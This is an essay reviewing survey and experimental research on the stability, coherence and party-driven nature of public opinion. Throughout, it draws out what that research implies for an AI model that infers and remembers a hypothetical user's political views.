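There is more evidence on immigration, because some panels asked several questions about it many times. In the Dutch panel that Kustov and colleagues used, people's average answers to six questions correlated at 0.72 between 2008 and 2017, compared with 0.51 for single questions. In Britain, the figures from 2014 to 2017 were 0.81 and 0.71. After a statistical correction for measurement error, the estimated stability from one round to the next was never below 0.93 in the three panels they tested, and views moved by a shock quickly returned to where they had been. Views were less stable among people under 30, whose averages in the Dutch panel correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.75 for older people.

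Kustov and colleagues also looked for the source of the noise. If people answer from whatever is on their minds, a news story about a crime by an immigrant should push all their answers that day in the same direction. If they misunderstand a particular question, they should make the same error each time they see it. The second pattern was more common. This supports the noisy-questions explanation, although a lasting view on one aspect of immigration, such as asylum, would produce the same pattern.

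Kustov and colleagues found only small differences by education, political interest and factual knowledge, which they count as evidence against Converse. But Freeder and colleagues consider these general measures poor substitutes for placement knowledge. Immigration may also be unusual, since people can react to it, as they do to abortion, without knowing where the parties stand. Kustov and colleagues concede that the meaning of the random part remains open, but argue that it is too small to affect their conclusion. That may be true of an average of six questions, but it's harder to call the random part small for single questions, which correlate at 0.51.

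### How much of one answer lasts

The evidence for settled dispositions is compatible with the earlier finding, also from the General Social Survey, that volatile influences dominate people's answers on immigration and on military, welfare and environmental spending. A person's baseline can be fixed and still make up only a small part of any one answer. Kiley and Vaisey also found inconsistent answers about spending. By contrast, lasting or slowly changing influences accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in party identification.

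Even if the volatile part were all opinion and no error, it would hardly be reassuring, because views that fade so quickly are easy to change. The exact shares also depend on the statistical model. Hout and Hastings estimate the reliability of a typical question on taxes and spending at 0.68. That is hard to reconcile with so little of each answer lasting, unless people's views on spending changed considerably between interviews.

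An experiment in Finland used a much shorter interval. Shortly after the April 2023 parliamentary election, researchers asked 3,175 members of an online panel to rate ten policy proposals twice, about ten days apart on average. To separate random error from the effects of the scale and the tendency to agree with anything, they randomly varied whether the scale had 5 or 11 points and whether the favorable or the unfavorable end came first. About 76 percent of the variation in the ratings reflected people's views on the proposals, and 23 percent was random. The scale and the tendency to agree together accounted for less than 1 percent.

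So the format of the scale doesn't make answers noisy, at least for questions like these. The wording of the proposals could still add noise, because the experiment didn't vary it. Random error here also includes guesses by people who have no opinion. Less interested people gave slightly noisier answers overall, but on the item about corporations, views accounted for 60 percent of the variation in their answers, compared with 73 percent among the very interested.

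The 76 percent figure also measures stability over only ten days. An opinion that fades after a month would count as a view in the Finnish data and as noise in a panel that re-interviews people after two years. Some people may simply have remembered their first answer. The Finnish figure is relevant to an assistant continuing a conversation from last week, but something Dana said in April is less likely to still hold if the assistant relies on it in December.

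### One question or twenty

Freeder and colleagues also examined 25 economic questions that an American panel answered in both 1992 and 1996. They divided people into fifths by general political knowledge because the survey didn't ask for enough party placements. The table shows the correlation between people's average answers in the two years, and what the averaging formula predicts for 20 interchangeable questions.

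| Political knowledge | 1 question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions | Formula for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Middle fifth | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Highest fifth | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Both sides of the debate agree that one answer to one question is a weak basis for predicting what anyone will say four years later, even someone in the highest fifth. If Achen is right, Dana has a view and the system has measured it badly, so it should treat her answer as a rough estimate and ask again. If Freeder and colleagues are right, she may have no firm view on that issue, and a better-worded question wouldn't help much. The system would then do better to treat her view as unknown, or to wait and ask her when the issue comes up.

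Asking twenty questions instead of one makes a large difference for people who know a lot about politics. A system can then estimate their general economic outlook, which will probably still hold in four years, whether single answers vary because of unstable opinions or noisy questions. Among the fifth of people who know the least, twenty questions do no better than one question does among the fifth who know the most. This group's results fall furthest below what the formula predicts, either because their views change or because their views on one economic issue have little to do with their views on another. More questions of the same kind would not fix either problem, since the correlation was still only 0.52 with all 25.

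A person's general outlook also only weakly predicts their view of a particular policy. In the breakdown that fit the 1972–76 panel, even a perfect measure of someone's general economic view would correlate at only 0.39 (the square root of 0.15) with their answer on one issue. Their answer to the same question four years earlier had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.43. A system would probably learn more about Dana's view of a heating subsidy by asking her about it on several occasions than by asking her twenty questions about economics in one sitting. Spreading the questions out would also help to average out the effects of a mood or news story that influences all of her answers on one day.

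An assistant that always replaces an old answer with a newer one treats people as active updaters. For most of the items Kiley and Vaisey studied, an answer from four years ago was about as good a guide as one from two years ago, so it would be better to average the two. The newer answer deserves more weight if Dana is under 30, if public opinion on the issue is shifting quickly, or if she says she has changed her mind.

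## Answers across issues: do people's views fit together?

An assistant that has never asked Dana about heating subsidies can only guess her view from her other opinions. The guess is more reliable when people's views on one issue predict their views on others, which Converse called static constraint. He also described dynamic constraint, which is how likely a change in one view is to change another, but he measured only the static kind.

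### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse compared people running for Congress in 1958 with a sample of the general public from the same year, using similar questions on four domestic and three foreign issues. For every pair of issues, he calculated a coefficient similar to a correlation. The table shows the average coefficients, ignoring whether they were positive or negative.

| | Candidates | Public |
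|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' views on domestic issues predicted their views on foreign policy slightly better than the public's views on one domestic issue predicted its views on another. Among the public, party preference barely predicted opinions on policy.

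The correlations behind these averages vary widely. Among the public, support for guaranteed jobs correlated fairly well with support for federal aid to schools (0.45, compared with 0.62 among candidates). But views on guaranteed jobs were almost unrelated to views on the government's role in power and housing (0.08, compared with 0.59 among candidates). Converse thought most people were guessing on the power and housing item, and guesses don't correlate with anything. So the gap between candidates and voters partly reflects unstable answers, not only how people combine their views.

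Sometimes the public's views went together in the opposite way from the candidates'. Candidates who favored federal aid to schools tended to favor involvement abroad (0.35), while members of the public who favored school aid tended slightly to oppose involvement abroad (−0.17). Using the candidates' pattern to predict voters' views on one of these issues from their views on the other would have been less accurate than flipping a coin.

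### Groups instead of ideologies

One pair of questions was an exception. The public's views on school desegregation and on fair treatment for Black people in jobs and housing correlated at 0.57, higher than any of the public's correlations in Converse's main comparison. For candidates, the figure was only 0.31. The comparison between the two groups is loose, because candidates were asked whether segregated schools should get federal aid, and some opposed federal aid to any school.

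Converse thought that for most voters both questions came down to whether they sympathized with Black people, whereas candidates also had views about what the federal government should do. If he was right, ordinary people's views can fit together well when they concern a visible group. But people also need to know how a policy affects the group. One man Converse's team interviewed was a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, yet felt just as strongly that private business should handle power and housing. Converse believed the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists were supposed to think.

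Few people used broader principles to organize their opinions. In 1956 interviewers asked Americans to discuss the parties and candidates in their own words. Only 2.5 percent relied on an abstract standard such as the liberal-conservative scale, and another 9 percent mentioned one without relying on it much or clearly understanding it. The largest group, 42 percent, talked about which groups would gain or lose. Another 24 percent credited or blamed a party for good or bad times, or cared about a single policy. The remaining 22.5 percent didn't mention policy at all.

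People might understand ideological terms without using them, so in 1960 interviewers asked the same people which party was more conservative and what that meant. About 37 percent couldn't give a meaning, and only 17 percent gave one that Converse considered broad, such as a different attitude to change or to the welfare state. Close to half of those who gave a meaning talked about spending and saving money. One thought Republicans were more conservative because they were "more saving with money and our natural resources". If a user like that wrote "I'm a conservative" in an assistant's custom instructions, the assistant would probably infer much more than the user meant.

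### Guessing a view from other views

A simple calculation illustrates what weak constraint costs an assistant. Suppose that Converse's coefficients were ordinary correlations and that views followed a bell curve (a normal distribution). Let each issue's two sides be the views above and below the average. If two views correlate at r, the chance that a person is on the same side of both issues is

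1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Suppose an assistant guessed people's views on one domestic issue from their views on another. With a correlation of 0, it would be right 50 percent of the time, the same as a coin flip. With the public's correlation of 0.23, it would be right about 57 percent of the time, and with the candidates' 0.53, about 68 percent.

Knowing more of a person's views helps, but less than one might hope. If every pair of views correlates at r, the best prediction from k known views correlates with the missing view at

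√(k × r² / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

Putting this result into the first formula gives the chance of a correct guess.

| Correlation between any two views | 1 view known | 10 views known | Unlimited views known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (public) | 57% | 64% | 66% |
| 0.53 (candidates) | 68% | 75% | 76% |

The gains level off because, under these assumptions, the views have only one factor in common. Once the assistant has identified Dana's position on that factor, her other answers can't help it predict the part of her view that is specific to heating subsidies. Real models can predict more accurately if some issues are closely connected, or if the models also use facts such as a person's age or religion.

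Constraint has probably increased since the 1950s. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2020) cite two studies that found an increase and a third that found one only among the most politically interested and active Americans. They also cite research suggesting that constraint may be higher outside the United States. But it was weak in their own American surveys, which covered rail funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. Answers to questions on different topics had an average correlation of 0.06 in one online sample and 0.00 in another. Among congressional staff, journalists and other professionals, the average was 0.22. Converse asked about different topics, so comparing these figures with his can't show whether constraint has changed.

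Achen's objection also applies to constraint, because noisy questions would make it look weaker than it is. Broockman (2015) tested this in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* by asking the same Americans about 12 issues twice, in January and late February 2014. If noise alone hid a strong connection between issues, a person's answers to the same question should also have correlated weakly over time. Instead they correlated at 0.56 on average, while answers to different questions correlated at 0.13.

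These two figures also allow a rough correction for noise. If all the instability were noise, and all the questions equally noisy, the views behind the answers would correlate at 0.13/0.56, or about 0.23. This happens to match Converse's uncorrected figure for domestic issues, and it again gives a 57 percent chance of correctly guessing someone's side on one issue from their side on another. Noise therefore explains some of the weakness of the correlations, but most of it remains even after this generous correction.

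### Party packages and private reasons

Weak constraint doesn't necessarily mean that people's views are incoherent. Converse thought that logic had little to do with why beliefs go together. In his account, a very small number of people combine ideas into systems, and others learn them as packages. To people who know a package well, its parts seem to follow from one another, but people have held many other combinations. The Shakers, a religious community, dressed plainly and withdrew from the world, much like the Amish, but they loved technology and invented an early washing machine. By Converse's time, the American temperance movement against alcohol seemed a natural ally of the small-town right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

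Parties also have practical reasons for combining the policies they do. A party that needs the votes of both gun owners and business owners will promise few gun controls and low taxes, although neither policy implies the other. A voter who supports both may have thought hard about them or may simply have learned what the party stands for, and researchers can't tell which from measures of constraint.

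Dana might oppose the carbon tax and support the heating subsidy because both positions keep energy bills low. That is a good reason, but she would look inconsistent on a left–right scale. Some of the variation between people is stable and unrelated to ideology, so Converse was too quick to reject the idea of a private logic like hers on the grounds that most people's answers were unstable.

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, reanalyzed Broockman's survey and divided the variation in answers into three parts. A left–right dimension accounted for 14 percent, and stable views that this dimension couldn't predict accounted for 42 percent. The remaining 45 percent was unstable (the figures are rounded). Among people who knew more than average about politics, the left–right share rose to 23 percent and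 the unstable share fell to 38 percent. In a parallel survey of state legislators, left–right ideology explained 55 percent of the variation, compared with 15 percent for the public on the same issues.

Views on immigration and marijuana were relatively stable but almost impossible to predict from people's other views. Views on labor unions were unstable and unpredictable. Views on taxes and Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, were among the easiest to predict from ideology. An assistant therefore has more reason to guess Dana's view on taxes from her general outlook than to guess her view on immigration, which it would do better to ask her about.

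A second dimension, which lets people be left-wing on economics and right-wing on social issues, for example, raised the share that ideology explained from 14 to 24 percent. More of the stable variation still fell outside the common patterns than inside them. But this doesn't show that people connect their views by a logic of their own, since someone could hold 13 firm opinions that have nothing to do with one another. These surveys didn't ask people for their reasons, which an assistant would have to do to find out whether Dana's views on the tax and the subsidy are connected. The two rounds were also less than two months apart, so some of the views counted as stable may not last a year.

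### Moderates and people with mixed views

People whose answers don't lean consistently left or right get a middling score on a left–right scale, which makes them look moderate. Broockman objects that someone who wants the government to provide all health care and also wants to deport all undocumented immigrants would get the same score as someone who wants a compromise on both issues. An assistant that relied on the score would recommend compromises to the first person, who doesn't want them.

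To separate the two, Broockman wrote seven concrete policy options for each issue. One matched the typical Democratic position, one matched the typical Republican position, and one lay between them. Of the other four, two were further left than the Democratic position and two were further right than the Republican one. On a typical issue, 18 percent of people chose the middle option and about 45 percent chose one of the four extreme ones. People near the middle of the left–right scale were just as likely to choose extreme options as people at either end.

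The 45 percent figure probably overstates how many people want such policies. Since four of the seven options were extreme, someone who clicked at random would pick an extreme one 57 percent of the time. Lauderdale and colleagues also found that people were more consistent about which direction they wanted policy to move than about how far. Still, random clicking alone can't explain the result, because Broockman's respondents repeated their answers much more often than they would have by chance.

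In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) argue that most people in the middle really are centrists. They analyzed yes-or-no answers from about 285,000 participants in American surveys between 2010 and 2018 and sorted people into three types. They estimated that 73 percent answer as if they had a position on a left–right scale. For example, someone of this type who rejects a mildly conservative policy will usually reject a more strongly conservative one too. An estimated 21 percent have real opinions that don't fit the scale, and 6.5 percent answer as if at random.

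They checked the classification with two questions about the minimum wage. People they classified as centrists were especially likely to oppose both abolishing it and raising it to 15 dollars an hour, as genuine moderates should. People who seemed to answer at random were the most likely to support both, but only 10 of the 770 people who answered these questions were in that group.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, identify a serious flaw in the method. It assumes that everyone whose views don't fit the scale has the same chance of saying yes to any given question, so that category can capture only one pattern of mixed views. If it captures people who are left-wing on economics and right-wing on social issues, the method usually classifies people with the opposite combination as moderates, because their left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out.

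Broockman and Lauderdale demonstrated this with simulated people whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated. The method classified three-quarters of them as fitting the left–right scale. The original estimates also ranged from 62 percent in 2015 to 82 percent in 2017. The structure of public opinion is unlikely to have changed that fast, so the figure probably depends a lot on which questions a survey includes.

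The reply is convincing about the 73 percent, but it doesn't show that centrists are rare, and the minimum wage result suggests that some exist. The lower figures that Broockman and Lauderdale cite measure different things. Lauderdale and colleagues estimate that ideology makes up about a quarter of the stable variation in opinion. Ahler and Broockman's *The Delegate Paradox* finds that only 30 percent of voters prefer a candidate who shares their broad ideology to one who matches their particular mix of positions. For personalization, this suggests that most people would rather have an assistant match their views issue by issue.

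Some people who call themselves moderate may have no ideology. Fowler and colleagues attribute this view to Donald Kinder and Nathan Kalmoe's book *Neither Liberal nor Conservative* (2017), which notes that self-described moderates tend to be less educated, less informed and less politically active than others. In a large 2020 American election survey, 23 percent of respondents called themselves moderate, and another 17 percent said they hadn't thought much about where they stood.

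More recently, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party and had a language model group the answers. According to the data journalism site Strength In Numbers (2026), most self-described moderates wanted a party that was left-wing, right-wing, focused on the cost of living, or opposed to the political system, rather than a centrist one. The groups depend on how the model sorted the answers, but the result is another reason for an assistant not to infer policy positions from the word "moderate".

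### When one opinion changes

Suppose Dana reads an article and drops her opposition to the carbon tax. If her views exhibit dynamic constraint, an assistant should also revise its guesses about her views on related issues. Coppock and Green tested whether opinions move together by giving people newspaper opinion pieces, each criticizing government involvement in one area: rail funding, income tax, veterans' health care or banking. Participants then answered questions about all four areas. If a piece had made its readers more skeptical of government in general, their views on the other three areas should have shifted too.

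The articles persuaded readers on their own topics, moving opinions by 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) in one online sample, about 0.25 in another, and 0.22 in a sample of 2,181 congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and finance workers. Their effects on the other topics were close to zero in all three samples. Overall, this spillover was 1.4 percent of the direct effect, with a margin of error from −8 to 6 percent. Follow-up interviews ten days and a month later found no delayed spillover.

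This is strong evidence that the articles didn't change anyone's general view of government. It's weaker evidence that people's views are disconnected, because a sensible reader could decide that rail subsidies waste money without concluding anything about income tax. Coppock and Green then tried more closely related issues. In one experiment, they asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half the participants, the question specified employers with deeply held religious convictions. This raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, but didn't make people more willing to excuse local officials from issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples. However, because the added words changed the question, someone could answer the two versions differently without having changed their mind. There would then be no change of opinion to spread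 to the marriage license question.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Participants saw one of two graphs of the same figures on American income inequality, one of which made the increase look much larger. People who saw that graph were about 25 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had risen, but their views on whether the economic system was fair hardly changed. Coppock and Green acknowledge that the people whose opinions are easiest to change may also have the least connected opinions. There are also exceptions. In one study they cite, doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed people's views on gay rights.

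The professionals' views on different topics correlated more strongly than the public's, yet changing one view didn't affect the others. This suggests they probably didn't form their views by applying a principle to each issue in turn. Coppock and Green suggest that politicians and other insiders learn to be consistent because colleagues and commentators criticize them when they aren't.

To test the effect of such criticism, the researchers found people who said they wanted a smaller government with fewer services but also more spending on education. The researchers pointed out the mismatch to half of these people, then asked all of them about five other kinds of spending, such as defense and health care for the poor. On a scale from −1 (cut everything) to 1 (increase everything), the reminder lowered support for spending by 0.17 in one sample and 0.15 in another.

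It isn't clear that the reminder brought people closer to what they really thought, since a person can reasonably want both a smaller government and better-funded schools. Just asking people about related issues may also change their answers. Converse describes an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered logically related statements across a long questionnaire for students without mentioning the connection. When the students answered again a week later, they contradicted themselves less. An assistant that asks Dana about a dozen related policies, or remarks that her support for the subsidy seems at odds with her opposition to the tax, could make her views more predictable.

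## Experiments and panels on party influence

Dana's party may be a better guide for her assistant to her view of the carbon tax than her other opinions are. People who agree with their party on an issue give much more stable answers about it, but Freeder and colleagues left open whether they take the position from the party or choose the party because of it. If Dana took her view from the party, an assistant that learns her view is mostly learning what the party's leaders think.

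### How a party cue experiment works

To find out whether parties change opinions, researchers control who learns where a party stands. They ask everyone the same policy question, but a randomly chosen group first reads a party cue, such as a leader's position. Chance alone decides who reads it, so the groups should otherwise have the same views on average, and

effect of the cue = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

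Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, asked American adults in January 2021 about five issues, including foreign aid and single-payer health care. For each issue, they randomly chose whether each participant saw the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, who always disagreed. Seeing these positions moved participants' answers toward the leader from their own side by an average of about half a point on a seven-point scale.

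Tappin and Hewitt asked again three days later, and about half of the effect remained among the 773 people who completed both surveys. The effect lasted at least as well among participants who hadn't given any opinions in the first survey, and who therefore couldn't be repeating an earlier answer. This suggests that people learned something from the cue. But the researchers deliberately picked issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects, so half a point is probably more than a cue usually achieves.

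Experiments can also understate parties' influence on opinion. Slothuus, in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion*, points out that many participants already know where the parties stand. They learn nothing new from a party cue, so it has little effect even if the party shaped their opinion years ago.

Parties usually take positions that their supporters would be expected to hold anyway. Trump was an exception because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues during his campaign. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) could therefore truthfully attribute either kind of position to him. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, one version of a question told participants that Trump supported a minimum wage of over $10 an hour, then asked whether they did too. A control group got the questions without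 Trump's name. The other issues included abortion, guns, immigration and health care.

Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow him, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. The conservatives are the most surprising group, since the label is supposed to describe a person's policy views.

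The design tests loyalty to only one unusual politician, but Democrats may not be very different. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* cites a 2019 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which liberals and conservatives were similarly receptive to cues. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Trump's positions had less influence on people's views about issues they considered important.

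### Letters from eight legislators

People who know they are in a study may answer differently than they otherwise would. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, avoided this problem by working with eight Democratic state legislators from the Midwest, who wrote to their constituents on official letterhead. The researchers first surveyed the constituents about four issues on which their legislator's position was likely to be unpopular. They then randomly assigned who would receive a letter about which issue, limiting the letters to positions the recipient didn't already share. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers phoned the constituents for what looked like an unrelated survey.

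In the first study, in 2013, one legislator wrote to about half of 1,146 constituents, and interviewers reached 395 of the 1,146 again. The letter made people 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator on the issue. That figure includes many recipients who probably never read it. Just over half of the recipients remembered getting mail from the legislator that year, compared with 20 percent of people who hadn't been on the mailing list. If the letter influenced only the extra 30 or so in every 100 who remembered it, it led about a fifth of them to agree with the legislator. That is a rough guess, because people can forget a letter that influenced them.

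The legislator had given short arguments for his positions, so those arguments could explain the letter's effect. To test this, the other seven legislators sent three kinds of letters in 2014. The first described only their background and local work. The second added a position with hardly any justification, and the third gave the same position with a longer argument. For example, a legislator who wanted a state-run pension plan for private workers either wrote that it would be good for residents or explained at length that the existing plan for public workers was solvent and that most Americans had no retirement savings.

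Letters that barely justified the legislator's position moved opinion by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), and longer letters moved it by 0.02, too little to distinguish from chance. The two effects didn't differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that arguments backfire, but they weren't necessary to move opinion. The legislators didn't lose measurable approval among constituents who had opposed their positions, and many of these constituents seem to have deferred to the legislator's judgment. Broockman and Butler reached only 33 percent of the original respondents again in the first study and 41 percent in the second, and older people were overrepresented in the follow-up samples. The follow-up surveys also can't show whether the changes lasted longer than about a week.

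### Following politicians or choosing them

In ordinary elections, researchers don't control which messages voters hear. Suppose 50 of 100 voters agree with their preferred candidate on a carbon tax before a campaign, and 70 agree after it. A survey taken only after the campaign can't show whether the additional 20 changed their view of the tax or switched candidates.

Gabriel Lenz, one of Freeder's co-authors, used panels to separate the two explanations in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). He started with people's opinions of the policy and the candidates from before they learned where the candidates stood. If voters choose politicians by policy, their earlier view of the tax should predict whether they later change candidates. If they follow politicians, their earlier choice of candidate should predict whether they later change their view of the tax. Broockman and Butler summarize this research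 as finding that people often adopt the views of politicians they already favor.

They also identify the main weakness of panel data, which is that it can show that people followed a candidate without showing why. Their example is the 1976 presidential debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford. Viewers tended to adopt their candidate's position on unemployment insurance, and their own earlier views on it didn't change what they thought of the candidates. But Democrats who moved toward Carter's position may have deferred to him or been convinced by his arguments because he appealed to values they shared.

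Parties rarely reverse themselves on major issues, and when they do, researchers seldom know what voters thought beforehand. Rune Slothuus expected that Denmark's budget deficits after the 2008 financial crisis would force parties to propose welfare cuts, so he asked a representative panel about several possible cuts before any party had suggested them. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard 2021) covers two cuts that parties then adopted. The center-right government reduced the maximum period of unemployment benefits from four years to two, with the support of the Danish People's Party. In his 2011 New Year's speech, Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen proposed abolishing a popular early retirement program that his Liberal Party had supported until then.

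Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow* gives the average support for each cut, on a scale from 0 to 1, among voters of the parties that reversed their positions.

| Cut | Voters of | Before the reversal | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter unemployment benefits | Liberal Party and Danish People's Party | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| No early retirement program | Liberal Party | 0.69 | 0.87 |

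Voters of other parties kept their opinions. Supporters of the parties that changed position moved by around 15 percentage points on both issues, compared with similar people whose party hadn't changed. In one case, the interviews were less than two months apart. Since the panel followed the same individuals, people switching parties can't explain the shift. Slothuus and Bisgaard stress that some supporters went from opposing the cuts to supporting them. The typical supporter didn't, because supporters' average opinion on both issues was already above the middle of the scale before the parties changed position.

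No one randomized the reversals, and the parties presumably defended them, so the problem with the 1976 debates applies here too. Slothuus thinks that the parties informed their voters and that the voters didn't follow blindly. The effect probably also differs between people. In *Putting partisan influence into political context*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2023) studied two Finnish reforms and found that it varied with people's attachment to their party. Whatever the reason for the Danish shift, an assistant that had accurately recorded a Liberal voter's opinion of unemployment benefits in spring 2010 might have needed to update it by the following year.

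### Arguments and information

If party loyalty made people ignore everything else, an assistant could hardly call the resulting opinions their own. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether loyalty has this effect, using 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position to the message.

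The leader's position influenced participants, but it didn't meaningfully weaken the arguments' effect on them. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that people treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence. For example, if an argument alone would raise support for a policy by 4 points and the leader's opposition alone would lower it by 6, the two together would lower it by 2. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalyzed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the results. The experiment left out the talking points from friendly media that accompany leaders' positions in real politics.

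Some information weakens the effect of party cues. In an experiment that LSE (2019) describes, Democrats would favor either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which one their party supported. They stopped following the party cue once they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer people.

People might follow party cues because they lack the facts or because they don't bother to think. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, tested both explanations in two large experiments with American adults. Policy information reduced the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) adds that the strength of the effect varied by issue, and that some people may have used the information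 to work out which position suits their social group. For example, a Democrat who learns that a sales tax is regressive might oppose it because it seems unfair or because it sounds like a Republican policy.

A specific warning may reduce party influence where general effort doesn't. The University at Buffalo describes an experiment in which researchers warned people that party cues can bias their judgment. Among Republicans, the warning reduced the effect of learning that their party supported a policy by 13.8 percentage points. Among Democrats, it reduced the effect by 6 points, though this result was less certain. The warning made no significant difference for some other cues.

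Personal interests also limit how far people follow their party. In *Party over Pocketbook?*, Slothuus and Bisgaard studied people with a direct stake in a policy. Party cues moved their opinions at least as much as in earlier research, but didn't lead them to go against their own interests.

### When following a party is reasonable

Few people have time to study energy taxes. If Dana shares her party's values and believes that its politicians know more about the subject than she does, she can reasonably adopt their position. She would then be acting on her values without knowing much about the policy, and her opinion would be her own in roughly the sense that most people's opinions about medicine are.

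Some of the experiments fit the account that people use a party as a substitute for information, since people relied on it less when they got the information. If this account is right, they should also care why the party holds its position. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party significantly less if they learned that interest groups and donors had lobbied it into the position. People who followed out of pure loyalty would have no reason to react this way.

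The shortcut is hard to check. Dana relies on her party because she doesn't know much about carbon taxes, but she would need to know something about them to notice that its position conflicts with her values. The Democrats who would have accepted either tax show how this can go wrong. If they cared about the burden on poorer people, they would have been willing to support a tax that conflicted with that concern.

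If Dana opposes the tax because she trusts her party on energy policy, her trust is the lasting part of her view, and she will oppose the tax only as long as the party does. It would therefore help an assistant to note her reason along with her position. But the assistant can't fully rely on her explanation, because people often misjudge the reasons for their own opinions.

### Are stable opinions principled?

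If people follow parties that share their values, their most stable opinions should tend to match those values. Researchers since Converse have often assumed that stable opinions reflect something deeper. In *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, Dias (2025) found only one earlier study that had tested this assumption directly, using the foreign policy views of 301 people in a small American city.

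He used two much larger panels. The German one included 21,243 people and 43 policy questions between 2017 and 2021, with interviews about seven months apart on average. The Dutch one included 1,321 people and 11 questions between 2013 and 2023, with interviews about 13 months apart.

Dias calls an opinion principled if it matches the person's basic values, which are general beliefs about what is right or important. Both panels measured these with short descriptions of imaginary people, such as someone who wants to help those around them, and asked respondents how similar they were to each. Dias concentrated on two values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Self-transcendence is concern for the welfare of others, especially people unlike oneself, and for nature. Conservation is a desire for safety, order and tradition. (It has nothing to do with conserving nature, and people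 who score high on it tend to oppose environmental measures.)

Dias then used earlier studies to decide which opinions each value implies. For example, if a Dutch respondent scored high on self-transcendence, Dias counted agreeing that asylum should be easier to get as principled and disagreeing as unprincipled. He counted an opinion as stable if the person took the same side at the next interview, and treated a move to "neither agree nor disagree" as a change.

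Principled opinions were somewhat more stable than unprincipled ones. In the Dutch panel, 84.4 percent of principled opinions stayed on the same side, compared with 70.7 percent of the others. Dias notes that this 13.7-point gap is about half of what Converse's comparison between Congress and the public would suggest. On a stricter test in the German panel, people repeated their exact answer 54.1 percent of the time if it was principled and 51.2 percent if it wasn't.

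Next, Dias added whether an opinion matched the position of the person's party. He defined that position as the majority view among the party's supporters in the panel who took a side, rather than the view of its leaders or its program. He left out issues on which those supporters were too evenly divided. The table shows the German results as differences in the chance of staying on the same side, compared with opinions that matched neither the person's values nor the party's position. The figure for opinions that matched both combines his separate estimates.

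| | Conflicts with party | Matches party |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with values | 0 | +25.8 points |
| Matches values | +6.6 points | +28.1 points |

Among people who agreed with their party, opinions that fit their values were only 2.3 points more stable than opinions that didn't. Opinions that matched the party but conflicted with the person's values were about 19 points more stable than opinions that matched the person's values but conflicted with the party. Party agreement also mattered more among the most educated third, the third most interested in politics, and people for whom the value was especially important. The result was similar when Dias compared each person's opinions with one another, so it doesn't just reflect differences between people.

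Party agreement is not just a proxy for the two values. In Germany, differences between parties' supporters account for only 4 percent of the variation in conservation and 9 percent of the variation in self-transcendence, compared with 19 and 10 percent in the Netherlands. People in both countries are less attached to parties than Americans are, so American opinions might depend on party even more.

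Dias interprets these results as evidence of "partisan mimicry", but his coding probably misses some principled opinions. The German panel asked about a tax on carbon dioxide emissions, which his scheme says people high in self-transcendence should support. Someone who scores high on self-transcendence might oppose the tax because fuel bills hit poor families hardest. Dias would count that opinion as unprincipled, even though it comes directly from concern for others. Such mistakes would make principled opinions look less distinctive than they are.

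People with stable values also sometimes have to change their minds about a policy. Dias gives the example of whether Germany should increase its defense spending. Someone who cares about security might reasonably agree, then stop agreeing once the government has increased spending a lot, because the question is now about an increase from a higher level. An assistant that remembered only the first answer would keep recommending higher spending to a person who thinks it has risen enough.

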